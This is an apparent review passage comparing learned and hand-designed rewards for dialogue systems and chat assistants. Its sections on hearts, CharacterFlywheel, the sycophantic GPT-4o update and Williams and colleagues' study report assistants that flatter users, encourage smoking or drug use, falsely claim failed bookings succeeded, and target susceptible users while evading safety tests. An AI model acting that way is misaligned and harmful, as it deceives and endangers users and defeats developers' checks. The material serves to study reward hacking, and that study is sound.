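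Feng and colleagues used the reward to train a language model that writes whole replies. The model learned from recorded dialogues, without a simulator, by imitating the human operators' replies and giving more weight to those with a higher learned reward. In some experiments, it also wrote its own replies and adjusted them to increase their reward. To keep training stable, Feng and colleagues set the discount factor to 0. The model therefore optimises each reply only for that turn's reward, and will learn to ask a question that helps two turns later only if asking it already raises the learned reward for the current turn.

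The table shows results on 1,000 test dialogues, most of them averaged over five training runs. MinTL is the same kind of system without a learned reward, and CASPI is an earlier method that learns from pairs.

| Method | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL | 84.9 | 74.9 | 17.9 | 97.8 |
| CASPI, pairs | 91.4 | 82.8 | 17.7 | 104.8 |
| RewardNet, lists of three | 92.8 | 84.3 | 17.7 | 106.3 |
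| RewardMLE, lists of five | 91.5 | 83.4 | 19.0 | 106.4 |
| RewardNet, also trained on its own replies | 92.6 | 84.3 | 18.4 | 106.8 |

Most of the improvement over MinTL came from using a learned reward, since CASPI accounts for 7 of the 9 points. Longer lists added about 1.5 points. The last method beat CASPI in each of the five runs, although its scores ranged from 105.0 to 109.0. Learned rewards also helped when data were scarce. With a fifth of the training dialogues, the two basic list methods scored 99.8 and 100.2, slightly more than MinTL scored with all of them.

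These gains are in the same metric used to rank the training dialogues, so they don't show whether the metric is right. For more independent evidence, Feng and colleagues had ten people rate replies from 50 randomly chosen turns. On average, the raters found the new method's replies more appropriate and more fluent than those of CASPI and another strong system.

In all these tests, the user's messages came from the recordings. In one example, a competing system tells the user that it has booked a hotel, but the human operator had said in the original dialogue that the booking failed. The user's next message asks for the same booking at another hotel, which makes no sense as a response to the system. A method that imitates the operators closely is less likely to cause such mismatches, whether or not it would serve real users better.

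The losses work just as well with rankings from people. Developers of language models already use the pairwise version with human comparisons, which lets the reward capture preferences that nobody has managed to write as a formula. The developer then has to decide which people to ask and what questions to use.

### Changing the weights during training

The right balance between metrics may also vary from one reply to the next. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at ByteDance, where language models answer customers' questions and make sales calls about a loan service in the Douyin app. The replies must sound natural but also state the customer's credit limit and interest rate correctly.

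Summing a reward for accuracy and a reward for reply quality made both accuracy and quality worse. Training also became less stable, with the standard deviation of reasoning accuracy rising from 0.030 to 0.073. The MORE method therefore trains the two separately. In each round, it first trains the model to recall details from customer profiles and do calculations with them, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise. It then saves a copy of the model and trains the model to write better replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the copy.

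In this second stage, the model writes several replies to the same message. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, scores each of them for qualities such as naturalness, consistency with the customer's profile, faithfulness to the conversation and coverage of what the customer wants. A further score measures word overlap with a reference reply. MORE combines these with weights that it recalculates as training proceeds. For each reward, it computes the gradient, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to increase that reward. It then ranks the n rewards by the size of their gradients and sets the weights to

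λⱼ = 1 − (rank(j) − 1) / n

With five rewards, the largest gradient gets a weight of 1, and the others get 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

The weights adapt automatically, but the size of a quality's gradient shows how strongly the reward is currently changing the model, not how much customers care about that quality. A gradient may be large because the sample replies differ a lot in that respect. If every reply states the wrong interest rate, for example, they may all get the same low score for accuracy, and the gradient for accuracy will be small when accuracy matters most. The penalty for moving away from the accurate copy offers some protection against this. People still choose the list of qualities, the instructions to the judge and the formula that turns ranks into weights.

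The accuracy exercises also have gaps. In one example from the paper, the customer has a credit limit of 1,000 yuan and a coupon for an interest-free loan of up to 30,000 yuan, but the coupon expired the day before the call. The reference answer gives the limit, the coupon's value and expiry date, and the interest on several loans. A model could get all of these right and still offer the customer the expired coupon, and the error would be caught only if the judge noticed it.

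On the sales data, fixing the weights lowered the naturalness score from 1.65 to 0.97 and the reasoning score from 1.55 to 1.44. The ablation supports adaptive weights, but DeepSeek-R1 supplied both the rewards and these scores. Human annotators also judged 241 replies from each of several models and rated MORE's highest on every quality. They compared MORE with three other training methods, but not with a fixed-weight version of MORE.

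MORE also had a higher Combined Score than RewardNet on MultiWOZ 2.2 (107.4 vs. 102.2). This isn't a fair test of the two rewards, because MORE used a language model with about 8 billion parameters, while RewardNet used BART, a much smaller and older model.

ByteDance then tested MORE with real customers for 14 days. In sales calls, the share of people who completed a transaction the same day was 16.5 per cent higher than with the previous system. In customer service, satisfaction rose by 1.1 per cent and transfers to human agents fell by 1.8 per cent. The previous systems were a script for the sales calls and a search through prepared answers for customer service, so a language model trained with fixed weights might have matched these gains. Li and colleagues warn that developers must balance pursuing sales against the duty to give customers clear and accurate information. Developers of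 chat assistants face the same problem of balance when they combine users' reactions with scores for helpfulness and safety.

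## What a learned reward leaves out

A learned reward can predict users' reactions accurately and still train a policy that its developers have to withdraw. One reason is that ratings cover only part of what the developers want. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) gives the example of a 23-year-old who hopes to work as a fashion model and asks a chat assistant whether to start smoking to stay thin. The assistant calls the idea smart and ends with "Go for it!" A user who hoped for that answer may well give it a thumbs-up, and a reward model that predicts the thumbs-up is correct, but the rating doesn't reflect what smoking will do to the user's health.

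In other cases the rating is right, but the model's inputs don't show the reason for it. Suppose the restaurant system reads out a phone number with one digit wrong. The caller reaches a stranger and later rates the service poorly. A reward model that receives only the transcript can't tell this call from one with the right number, so it gives both the same score, as El Asri and colleagues' method did with unwanted appointments.

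A reward model can also be accurate on the dialogues in its training data but go wrong once the policy changes. Users of Meta's chat assistant often end a pleasant conversation by putting a heart on the assistant's goodbye. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the assistant on a reward that predicted hearts. In one conversation, the new version answered a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished them a wonderful day. Most goodbyes in the training data presumably came when the user was leaving, so the hearts on them are poor evidence of how users would react to a goodbye in reply to a greeting.

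More ratings of the same kind, from the same policy, would reduce random error but wouldn't fix any of these problems.

### Hearts as a reward

Developers usually train chat assistants on the judgements of paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and may not want the same things as users. Han and colleagues at Meta wanted to learn from users directly, so they used the heart reaction, which a user adds to a reply by pressing and holding the reply. They chose it because there were enough hearts for a large dataset, their meaning was clearly positive, and people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant.

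The evidence for the last point is a regression that controlled for the number of messages people sent on their first day and other factors. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. But only about 0.1 per cent of the assistant's messages receive a heart. If the regression measured hearts per message, 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate, and the largest increase in hearts that Han and colleagues later achieved would correspond to only about 0.02 per cent higher odds of staying. Cheerful people may also give more hearts and stay longer whatever the assistant does.

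The reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply will receive a heart. Han and colleagues built it from Llama 3 8B, a small language model, and trained it on a million replies. Its input was the reply, the user's latest message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The label y was 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise, and training minimised

Loss = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

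where p is the predicted probability. A prediction of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if the reply received a heart and 1.61 if it didn't. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers oversampled them to make up 10 per cent of the data. A missing heart is weak evidence of a bad reply, since users leave 99.9 per cent of replies without one.

P[Love] nevertheless predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, from conversations held after the training period, it scored the one with the heart higher 85 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that they had produced in live tests. But none of the ten had been trained to win hearts, so this test couldn't show how well the scores would predict hearts under optimisation.

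The researchers already knew that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and that it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely put a heart on them. Filtering the training data for safety hardly helped with refusals, so the researchers left the data mostly unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward.

They then trained a larger model, Llama 3 70B, with three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models fitted to annotators' comparisons of replies, and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third reward, P[Love], had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The policy wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

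In the live test, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million messages. The helpfulness scores and unsafe replies in the table come from separate tests on fixed prompts.

| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
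| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7 per cent with the lower weight and 28 per cent with the higher one. The larger increase is convincing, but the smaller one is less so. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 per cent and is probably too narrow, because it treats messages from the same user as independent. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed about the same length.

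With the higher weight, the assistant also began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so the policy had learned a real pattern and applied it where it made no sense. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

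Hearts did increase, so P[Love]'s predictions of users' reactions weren't wrong on average. The larger problem was that hearts measure warmth much better than usefulness, which even perfect predictions of hearts wouldn't fix.

### Four biases and a failed release

Another Meta team had the same kind of reactions but decided not to optimise them directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a language model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward was a Bradley–Terry preference model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

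In a small study, models predicting thumbs-up and continued conversation agreed closely with the preference model when comparing versions, and all three models' scores rose from version 7 to version 12. But agreement about existing versions isn't enough for policy training, which searches for high-scoring replies and will find ones where a user-signal model is wrong. Nie and colleagues identified four biases that training could exploit.

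A learned reward can leave out the value of a clarifying question when feedback is delayed. Users often don't react to the question but give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows it, so the model learns to prefer giving long answers over asking questions. A restaurant system trained this way would stop asking for the price range, even when knowing it would allow a better recommendation.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, flattery and wishes for a good night are common. This pattern led to the goodbyes in Han and colleagues' experiment.

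The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model can predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the reply. This wouldn't affect which candidate reply scored highest if they all continued the same scene in the same way. But if users react more positively to romance, the policy can raise its score by turning an ordinary conversation into a flirtatious one.

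Finally, the model relies too much on the mood of earlier turns. A user who has been delighted for ten minutes will probably approve of the next reply, even a mediocre one. Earlier mood therefore helps predict the user's reaction, but it doesn't help choose between candidate replies, because they all follow the same earlier turns.

Version 12 showed how far a reward model's score could diverge from users' behaviour. On conversations from users, the reward model preferred Version 12's replies to those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful releases. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. In a week-long live test, the share of time periods in which people used the characters hardly changed (+0.05 per cent), and use per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. Version 11 had raised the first measure by 4.5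 per cent and the second by 18.2 per cent.

Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted to the reward model for users' conversations. Emoji use had also jumped around V11 and V12, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. They now aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treat anything above 65 per cent as a warning. The next three versions stayed within this limit and engagement improved again, but a threshold based on one failed release may not suit another product.

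They no longer consider user-signal models for direct optimisation and cite the four biases and V12 as reasons, although they don't state that these models trained V12. The user-signal scores now only supplement the preference model in ranking samples. For each message, a model writes several replies, and the highest-ranked one enters the next version's fine-tuning data if its score is high enough.

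Using a signal only for ranking doesn't guarantee safety, since Han and colleagues also used P[Love] only to choose the best of four replies. The important difference is probably that P[Love] had more influence. Their experiment used separate prompts for it and repeated the selection over about 10,000 training steps, whereas Nie and colleagues rebuild the ranked dataset for each version and rely mainly on annotators' preferences. Nie and colleagues report no live test of the same ranking with and without the user signals, so how much those signals contribute is unknown.

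### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a more detailed account. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

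Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. In Han and colleagues' experiment, helpfulness had 70 per cent of the total weight before they added hearts and 54 per cent when hearts had a weight of 0.3. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It has published neither its weights nor a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data, so the size of the data's effect is unknown.

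The usual checks did not stop the release. The new version did well in automatic tests, and users in a small live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' positive response. The live tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up had an advantage in them. Such a test can confirm that users reacted as predicted, but not that their reactions were a good training target.

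### Users who can be misled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a policy learns to do when it is rewarded for user approval. They started with Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the current policy talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers then used an algorithm called KTO to train the policy on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, and started the next round with the updated policy.

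In this set-up, the simulated user rates every new conversation, including those unlike any in earlier rounds, so there is no separate reward model that could mispredict the user's reaction. The experiment therefore isolates the case where the rating itself is a poor measure of what the developer wants.

The policies learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings. In therapy-like conversations, the assistant encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use or violence. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.

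The fourth setting involved bookings. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, describes a user who wants a restaurant reservation. The assistant tries to book a table and gets an error message that the user can't see. Users gave low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

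These results depend on every user rewarding bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users doing so. The policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model. A developer who checked a random sample of ordinary conversations would probably miss the problem too.

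One objection is that the assistant hardly had to identify susceptible users, because its prompt described the user and implied that the susceptible ones were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. Williams and colleagues report that the effect remains when the description doesn't call them gullible. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could have similar information about real users.

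Nobody has repeated the experiment with real people, which would be expensive and, in some of these settings, unethical. Small changes to simulated users' instructions can also change their behaviour a great deal. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), asking them to use fewer polite phrases moved 11 of 18 customer-service tasks into a different difficulty group. The exact rates of harmful behaviour in Williams and colleagues' study therefore mean little. Their main argument depends only on a few real users being willing to reward such replies, which is plausible.

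Eshuijs and colleagues later extended three of the four settings to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. A language model other than the one that supplied the reward judged how much worse each policy treated susceptible users than others. The policies again learned to treat the two groups differently, but the effect of model size depended on the setting. In therapy, larger models exploited susceptible users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). Larger models exploited these users more in advice about risky actions (0.81) and in political questions (0.72).

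In further experiments, Eshuijs and colleagues traced this reversal to features of the settings, such as the assistant's role and the clues about which users were susceptible. In the therapy setting, the assistant acted as a therapist and the prompt described the user's character. In the other two settings, it had a general role and had to infer susceptibility from the user's writing, which larger models can presumably do better. Most existing safety tests didn't predict which models would become harmful. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger model, or one with good safety scores, will resist a bad reward.

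### Adding other rewards and filters

Developers often try to correct a partial label by adding a reward for what it misses. This works only if the added reward also scores the replies where the problem occurs. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the helpfulness model and P[Love] scored replies to separate prompts, so an unhelpful goodbye could win on the P[Love] prompts without any penalty. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when helpfulness is high. That should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and prevent most other goodbyes, but they left it for future work.

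The safety reward had some success. P[Love] tended to give higher scores to replies that complied with dangerous requests, yet unsafe replies rose by only about 1.4 percentage points with either weight. The size of the safety reward's effect can't be calculated without a version trained on hearts and helpfulness alone.

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into their training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, the policy's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly. Its scores on flattery and toxicity tests improved, however, so a developer who relied on those tests would think the remedy had worked. General examples of good behaviour apparently don't teach a policy how to respond to users who reward bad behaviour.

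GPT-4o-mini also filtered out harmful conversations before the policy could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that reservations had succeeded, but the assistant discouraged people from booking instead. The filter detected false statements more easily than leading questions. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed much of the harmful material, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

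Changing what the score measures may work better than adding to a score based on users' approval. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains a therapy assistant with simulated patients, but its reward comes from language-model judges that assess clinical skill and safety. In human ratings, the assistant's average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and its rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The judges' skill scores improved by almost the same amount, which suggests that the policy hadn't simply learned to exploit errors in their scoring. Violations are still too common for a service for vulnerable people, and the results don't show whether real patients would get better.

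### Limiting the training and refitting the reward

Stopping early or using a lower weight makes it harder for a policy to exploit a reward. With a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes, the most obvious fault, but some other faults had already appeared. Replies containing "bye" had risen by about three-fifths of their full increase, while hearts had risen by only about a third of theirs. This version also asked half as many follow-up questions as the original.

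The penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent these changes either. It measures how much the wording has changed, not whether the change is harmful, and even a small change such as adding a short goodbye can make an assistant much less useful. Nie and colleagues' limit on win rates has the same weakness, but it has the advantage that developers can check win rates before release.

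The training algorithm can also limit what a model learns. Eshuijs and colleagues' algorithm compares five replies to the same message, so a model that almost never writes harmful replies has little opportunity to learn from them. Williams and colleagues' method selected the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations in each round, which could pick out a rare harmful reply that a user loved. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that learning from a model's ordinary replies preserves some of its earlier safety training. Preserving it was easier in their therapy setting, where safe replies could also earn high rewards. But the protection was incomplete, since larger models became more harmful in the other two settings.

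The strongest evidence for refitting a reward comes from Nie and colleagues, who collected new comparisons as their policy changed and tested each preference model on later data. A model fitted to data up to September 2024 chose the annotators' preferred reply 72.5 per cent of the time on its latest batch, but only 56 to 58 per cent of the time on the next three. Refitting brought accuracy on each new batch to between 72 and 74 per cent and reduced accuracy on the old batches by almost nothing. On new batches of conversations that annotators held themselves, the September model's accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and refitting raised it to between 63 and 67 per cent.

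Some of this decline comes from changes in the characters, users and topics rather than in the policy. But fresh data also helped in a live comparison. Of two policies trained from the same starting point, the one trained on prompts from recent conversations led to 10.6 per cent more use per active user than the one trained on prompts from earlier versions.

Refitting requires new ratings for every version, and a reward that keeps changing can make training unstable, as it did with the discriminators. The new ratings must also include the dialogues that the model gets wrong. Su and colleagues' selective method didn't collect ratings for these dialogues when its classifier was confident but wrong.

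Even constantly refitting a learned reward can't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. If the label measures approval, training only makes a policy better at gaining approval, even when the label is accurate and up to date. Williams and colleagues' policies received fresh ratings in every round, and their behaviour became more extreme as training continued.

Some unwanted habits do not come from the reward. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before their reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns. The researchers now edit the training conversations as well.

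### Rewarding long-term outcomes

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This addresses the smoking example more directly than more thumbs-up ratings would, because the user may regret the advice later. But it makes the reward much harder to fit, because someone who stops using an assistant after two weeks has seen hundreds of replies and may have left for an unrelated reason, such as a new job. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] predicted live results well and that the same approach worked for several other signals, but they warned that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

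Longer-term measures have so far been more useful for testing policies than for training them. The drop in use per active user exposed V12's problems even though the reward model's score on users' conversations was unusually high. Even this measure covered only a week, and more use isn't necessarily good for the user. An assistant that encouraged users to depend on it would probably do well on both retention and time spent.

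Training over longer conversations may also give a policy more opportunity to manipulate people. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no clear increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this result to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as the algorithms improve. A long-term reward therefore needs to measure the user's interests well, as much as a short-term one does.

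### Hand-designed rewards are gamed too

Policies can exploit hand-written rewards too, so these problems don't show that developers should return to writing rewards by hand. A policy trained on the standard formula can gain points by hanging up on difficult callers, and one that earns two points for each confirmation can keep asking for the same detail. Williams and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately wrote faulty rewards. The language models learned to exploit the faults, and some of these habits carried over to tasks they hadn't trained on.

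A hand-designed reward may also fail to prevent the false booking. Suppose a program checks the restaurant's records, so a lie can't earn the 20 points for success. If the assistant lies and the user leaves after two turns, the return is −2. If it admits the error and spends two more turns looking for another table, the return is −4 when there isn't one. Honesty has the higher expected return only if those two turns produce a booking more than 10 per cent of the time. When the chance is lower, as it might be on a busy Saturday night, the assistant could learn to lie from the standard reward, without any user ratings.

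A designer can add a penalty for claiming a booking that isn't in the records. A reward fitted to the user's immediate reaction can't include that penalty, because the user doesn't know about the failure. But no simple check of the records can detect that the assistant has talked someone out of going to New York. Nie and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their policy sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space, so they kept the learned reward and added a hand-written penalty for very long replies. Together with changes to the training data and loss, this penalty reduced such loops by 57.8 per cent.

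Before training, a designer could do a single subtraction and find the incentive to lie about a booking. Han and colleagues could also have discovered in advance that goodbyes attract hearts by counting the hearts that goodbyes received in the training data, but they would first have had to suspect a link.

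## Learned and hand-designed rewards compared

Policies can exploit both learned and hand-written rewards, so a developer choosing between them needs experiments that train the same system on each. Such experiments exist, but set-up details unrelated to the reward can determine which one performs better.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of learned and hand-designed rewards should use the same network and learning algorithm for both. Even then, the result may hold only for that algorithm. Hou and colleagues' slot reward was the best of four with DQN and the worst with PPO.

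Both policies should also get the same warm-up before reinforcement learning. Kwan and colleagues report that most methods need one, and that imitating expert dialogues is a common choice. Takanobu and colleagues warmed up GDPL and all the baselines with five passes through the human data.

Policies being compared should train with the same simulator and preferably be tested with a second one, since GDPL's lead over PPO shrank from 27 percentage points to 1.4 when the simulator changed. They should also use the same number of dialogues, counting those used to build the reward. A policy that trains on 850 calls with a reward model built from 8,565 earlier ones has used 9,415 calls, even if most of them needed no rating.

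Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Researchers may spend months adjusting their own method and then run the competing method with default settings. When Ultes and colleagues replaced the default success reward of 20 with 47, the success rate in the laptop domain rose by 10 percentage points. A learned reward that outperforms the default formula by that much may do so only because the default weight was badly chosen.

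Finally, comparing the two policies requires a common measure, which their returns can't provide. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90 per cent of calls and takes ten turns, while policy B succeeds in 80 per cent and takes six. If success earns 60 points and each turn loses one, A averages 44 points and B averages 42. If success earns 20, A averages 8 and B averages 10. If a developer trained A on the first reward and B on the second, each policy would score higher than the other under its own reward. A's 44 is larger than B's 10 only because the first reward gives more points for success.

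Success rate favours the hand-designed reward, which consists mostly of success, and estimated IQ favours the IQ reward. A biased metric can still be informative when the policy it favours loses, as when PPO scored lower than GDPL on the hand-designed formula. The closest thing to a neutral metric is the judgement of people who talk to both policies without knowing which is which.

In simulation, the hand-designed baseline usually also has the advantage of access to the user's true goal. Takanobu and colleagues stress that PPO and ACER did poorly even with this information. On a public telephone line, S would have to come from callers' reports or a prediction, both of which are less reliable.

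The right baseline therefore depends on whether the developer plans to train on live calls or in simulation. For live calls, the developer should compare the learned reward with one that uses the noisier S. For simulation, the baseline should use the goal, because the simulator already needs one to play the user. A learned reward that doesn't use the goal in that setting leaves out information that is already available.

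### Reruns of Guided Dialog Policy Learning

In *Rethinking Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020) reran GDPL and PPO five times each with the original simulator and the same hand-designed reward. GDPL succeeded in 81.7 per cent of dialogues and PPO in 57.4 per cent, so GDPL kept most of its original advantage.

They also tested a policy that used the same kind of network but only imitated the human dialogues. It succeeded 57.2 per cent of the time in an average of 12.7 turns, compared with 15.6 turns for PPO. Under the hand-designed reward, this policy earns about 16 points per dialogue and PPO about 13. PPO therefore seems to have gained nothing from reinforcement learning, even when measured by its own reward. This looks more like a failure of training than a result of rewarding the wrong behaviour.

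GDPL's gain depended on having enough human data. With 10 per cent of the training examples, imitation alone succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time and GDPL 21.2 per cent, so training with the learned reward made the starting policy worse. With 40 per cent of the examples, GDPL succeeded 68.0 per cent of the time and imitation alone 59.0 per cent.

Improving the network used for imitation raised success even more than the learned reward did. When Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke gave each of the 166 possible dialogue acts its own output layer, success rose from 57.2 to 86.3 per cent, without a reward or a simulator. Another imitation policy, which chose its acts one after another, succeeded 81.6 per cent of the time, and 70.4 per cent when trained on a tenth of the examples.

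Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then read 100 pairs of dialogues for each of three comparisons with GDPL. They preferred GDPL to the policy with separate output layers in 50 pairs and preferred the other policy in 42. Against the policy that chose its acts in sequence, GDPL won 44 and lost 50. These margins are small enough to be chance. The paper's third policy, which combined separate output layers with a learned reward but no simulator, had the highest success rate (87.4 per cent) but lost to GDPL by 39 to 51. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke suspect that it annoyed people with unnecessary information. Success depends only on whether the system supplies everything the user asked for, so adding a postcode the user didn't request doesn't lower a policy's success rate.

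The result was different in ConvLab, a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, where Li, Lee and colleagues found that GDPL's performance levelled off below PPO's. To keep GDPL's training stable, they gave it human dialogues at regular intervals. A policy that received those dialogues and no reward did better than GDPL, so the learned reward hurt performance here. They tried various settings for GDPL without success.

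They suggest two reasons why their results differ from the original ones. Their system had 300 actions to choose from, about twice as many as in the original. It also had to choose one action per turn, while the original policy could perform any number at once and so could succeed more easily.

ConvLab's successor, ConvLab-2, comes from Microsoft Research and the conversational AI group at Tsinghua University, where researchers developed GDPL. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues say in the toolkit's paper, *ConvLab-2* (2020), that GDPL achieves state-of-the-art performance on MultiWOZ. But on the project's page, thu-coai's *ConvLab-2*, PPO succeeds in 71.7 per cent of 1,000 simulated dialogues and GDPL in only 38.4 per cent, when each is tested in a complete system with the same modules for understanding, tracking and generating language. An apparently earlier copy of the page gives 56.6 per cent for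 PPO and 49.5 per cent for GDPL.

| Test | Imitation only | PPO | GDPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takanobu and colleagues, original | – | 59.1% | 86.5% |
| Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, original set-up | 57.2% | 57.4% | 81.7% |
| Li, Lee and colleagues, ConvLab | about 33% at the start | about 87% | about 81% |
| ConvLab-2, earlier copy, policy alone | 56% | 74% | 58% |
| ConvLab-2, later copy, policy alone | 56% | 89% | 58% |
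| ConvLab-2, earlier copy, complete system | 48.4% | 56.6% | 49.5% |
| ConvLab-2, later copy, complete system | 35.9% | 71.7% | 38.4% |

GDPL's advantage holds in its original set-up but not in either toolkit. The reversal in ConvLab-2 is especially striking because the toolkit's developers had no obvious reason to handicap their own group's method.

Tuning probably explains part of it. In tests of the policy alone, PPO's success rate rose from 74 to 89 per cent between the two copies of the page, while the figures for imitation and GDPL didn't change, so somebody evidently improved PPO and left the others as they were. GDPL is only 2 percentage points ahead of imitation in these tests, compared with nearly 25 in the rerun by Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke. The ConvLab-2 version of GDPL may therefore not have learned much from its reward.

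The hand-designed reward may also have been better than the one in the GDPL paper. A change to the toolkit's code, *update get_reward* by aaa123git, contains a rule that gives 40 points in a turn when the whole task is complete, 5 when the current domain is complete, and −1 otherwise. Suppose a user needs a hotel, a restaurant and a train, and the system completes them in turns 4, 7 and 10. It earns 5 + 5 + 40 − 7 = 43 points. If it never finds the train and the conversation ends after ten turns, it earns 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. A system that arranges nothing in ten turns earns −10. Under the GDPL paper's reward, both failures earn −50.

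This partial credit gives the policy feedback on its progress during the dialogue, which was supposed to be an advantage of learned rewards. It may also create a loophole. Unless the check for completing a domain prevents it, the rule gives 5 points for every turn in which a finished domain is still the current one. Nine more turns about a hotel the system has already booked would earn 45 points, more than the reward for completing the task. Neither copy of the project's page specifies which reward PPO used, so the effect of this rule on the results in the table is uncertain.

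The figures from ConvLab-2 have other weaknesses. thu-coai warn that the figures come from older versions of the code and plan to update them after improving the simulated user. Someone who reran a different system from the table reported on GitHub a success rate of 29.5 per cent instead of about 34, and noticed that the simulated user kept asking for the type of car after the system had said "BMW". A policy can lose points because of simulator errors like this. The gap of 33 percentage points between PPO and GDPL is too large to be due to chance in 1,000 test dialogues, but it could still depend on how well each policy's training happened to go.

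### Whether simulated success predicts human judgement

All the success rates in these reruns come from simulated users. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested how well such results predict people's experience. They built 16 complete dialogue systems from different modules and ran each with the same 1,000 user goals. They then chose five of the systems and had 100 Mechanical Turk workers talk to each and judge whether it had completed the task.

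| System | Success in simulation | Success judged by people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, hand-written policy | 80.9% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Learned tracker, hand-written policy | 27.8% | 27% | 0.72 |
| Separate tracker, learned policy that writes replies | 47.7% | 23% | 0.53 |
| Learned tracker, learned policy that writes replies | 40.4% | 14% | 0.46 |
| One network for everything | 48.5% | 23% | 0.55 |

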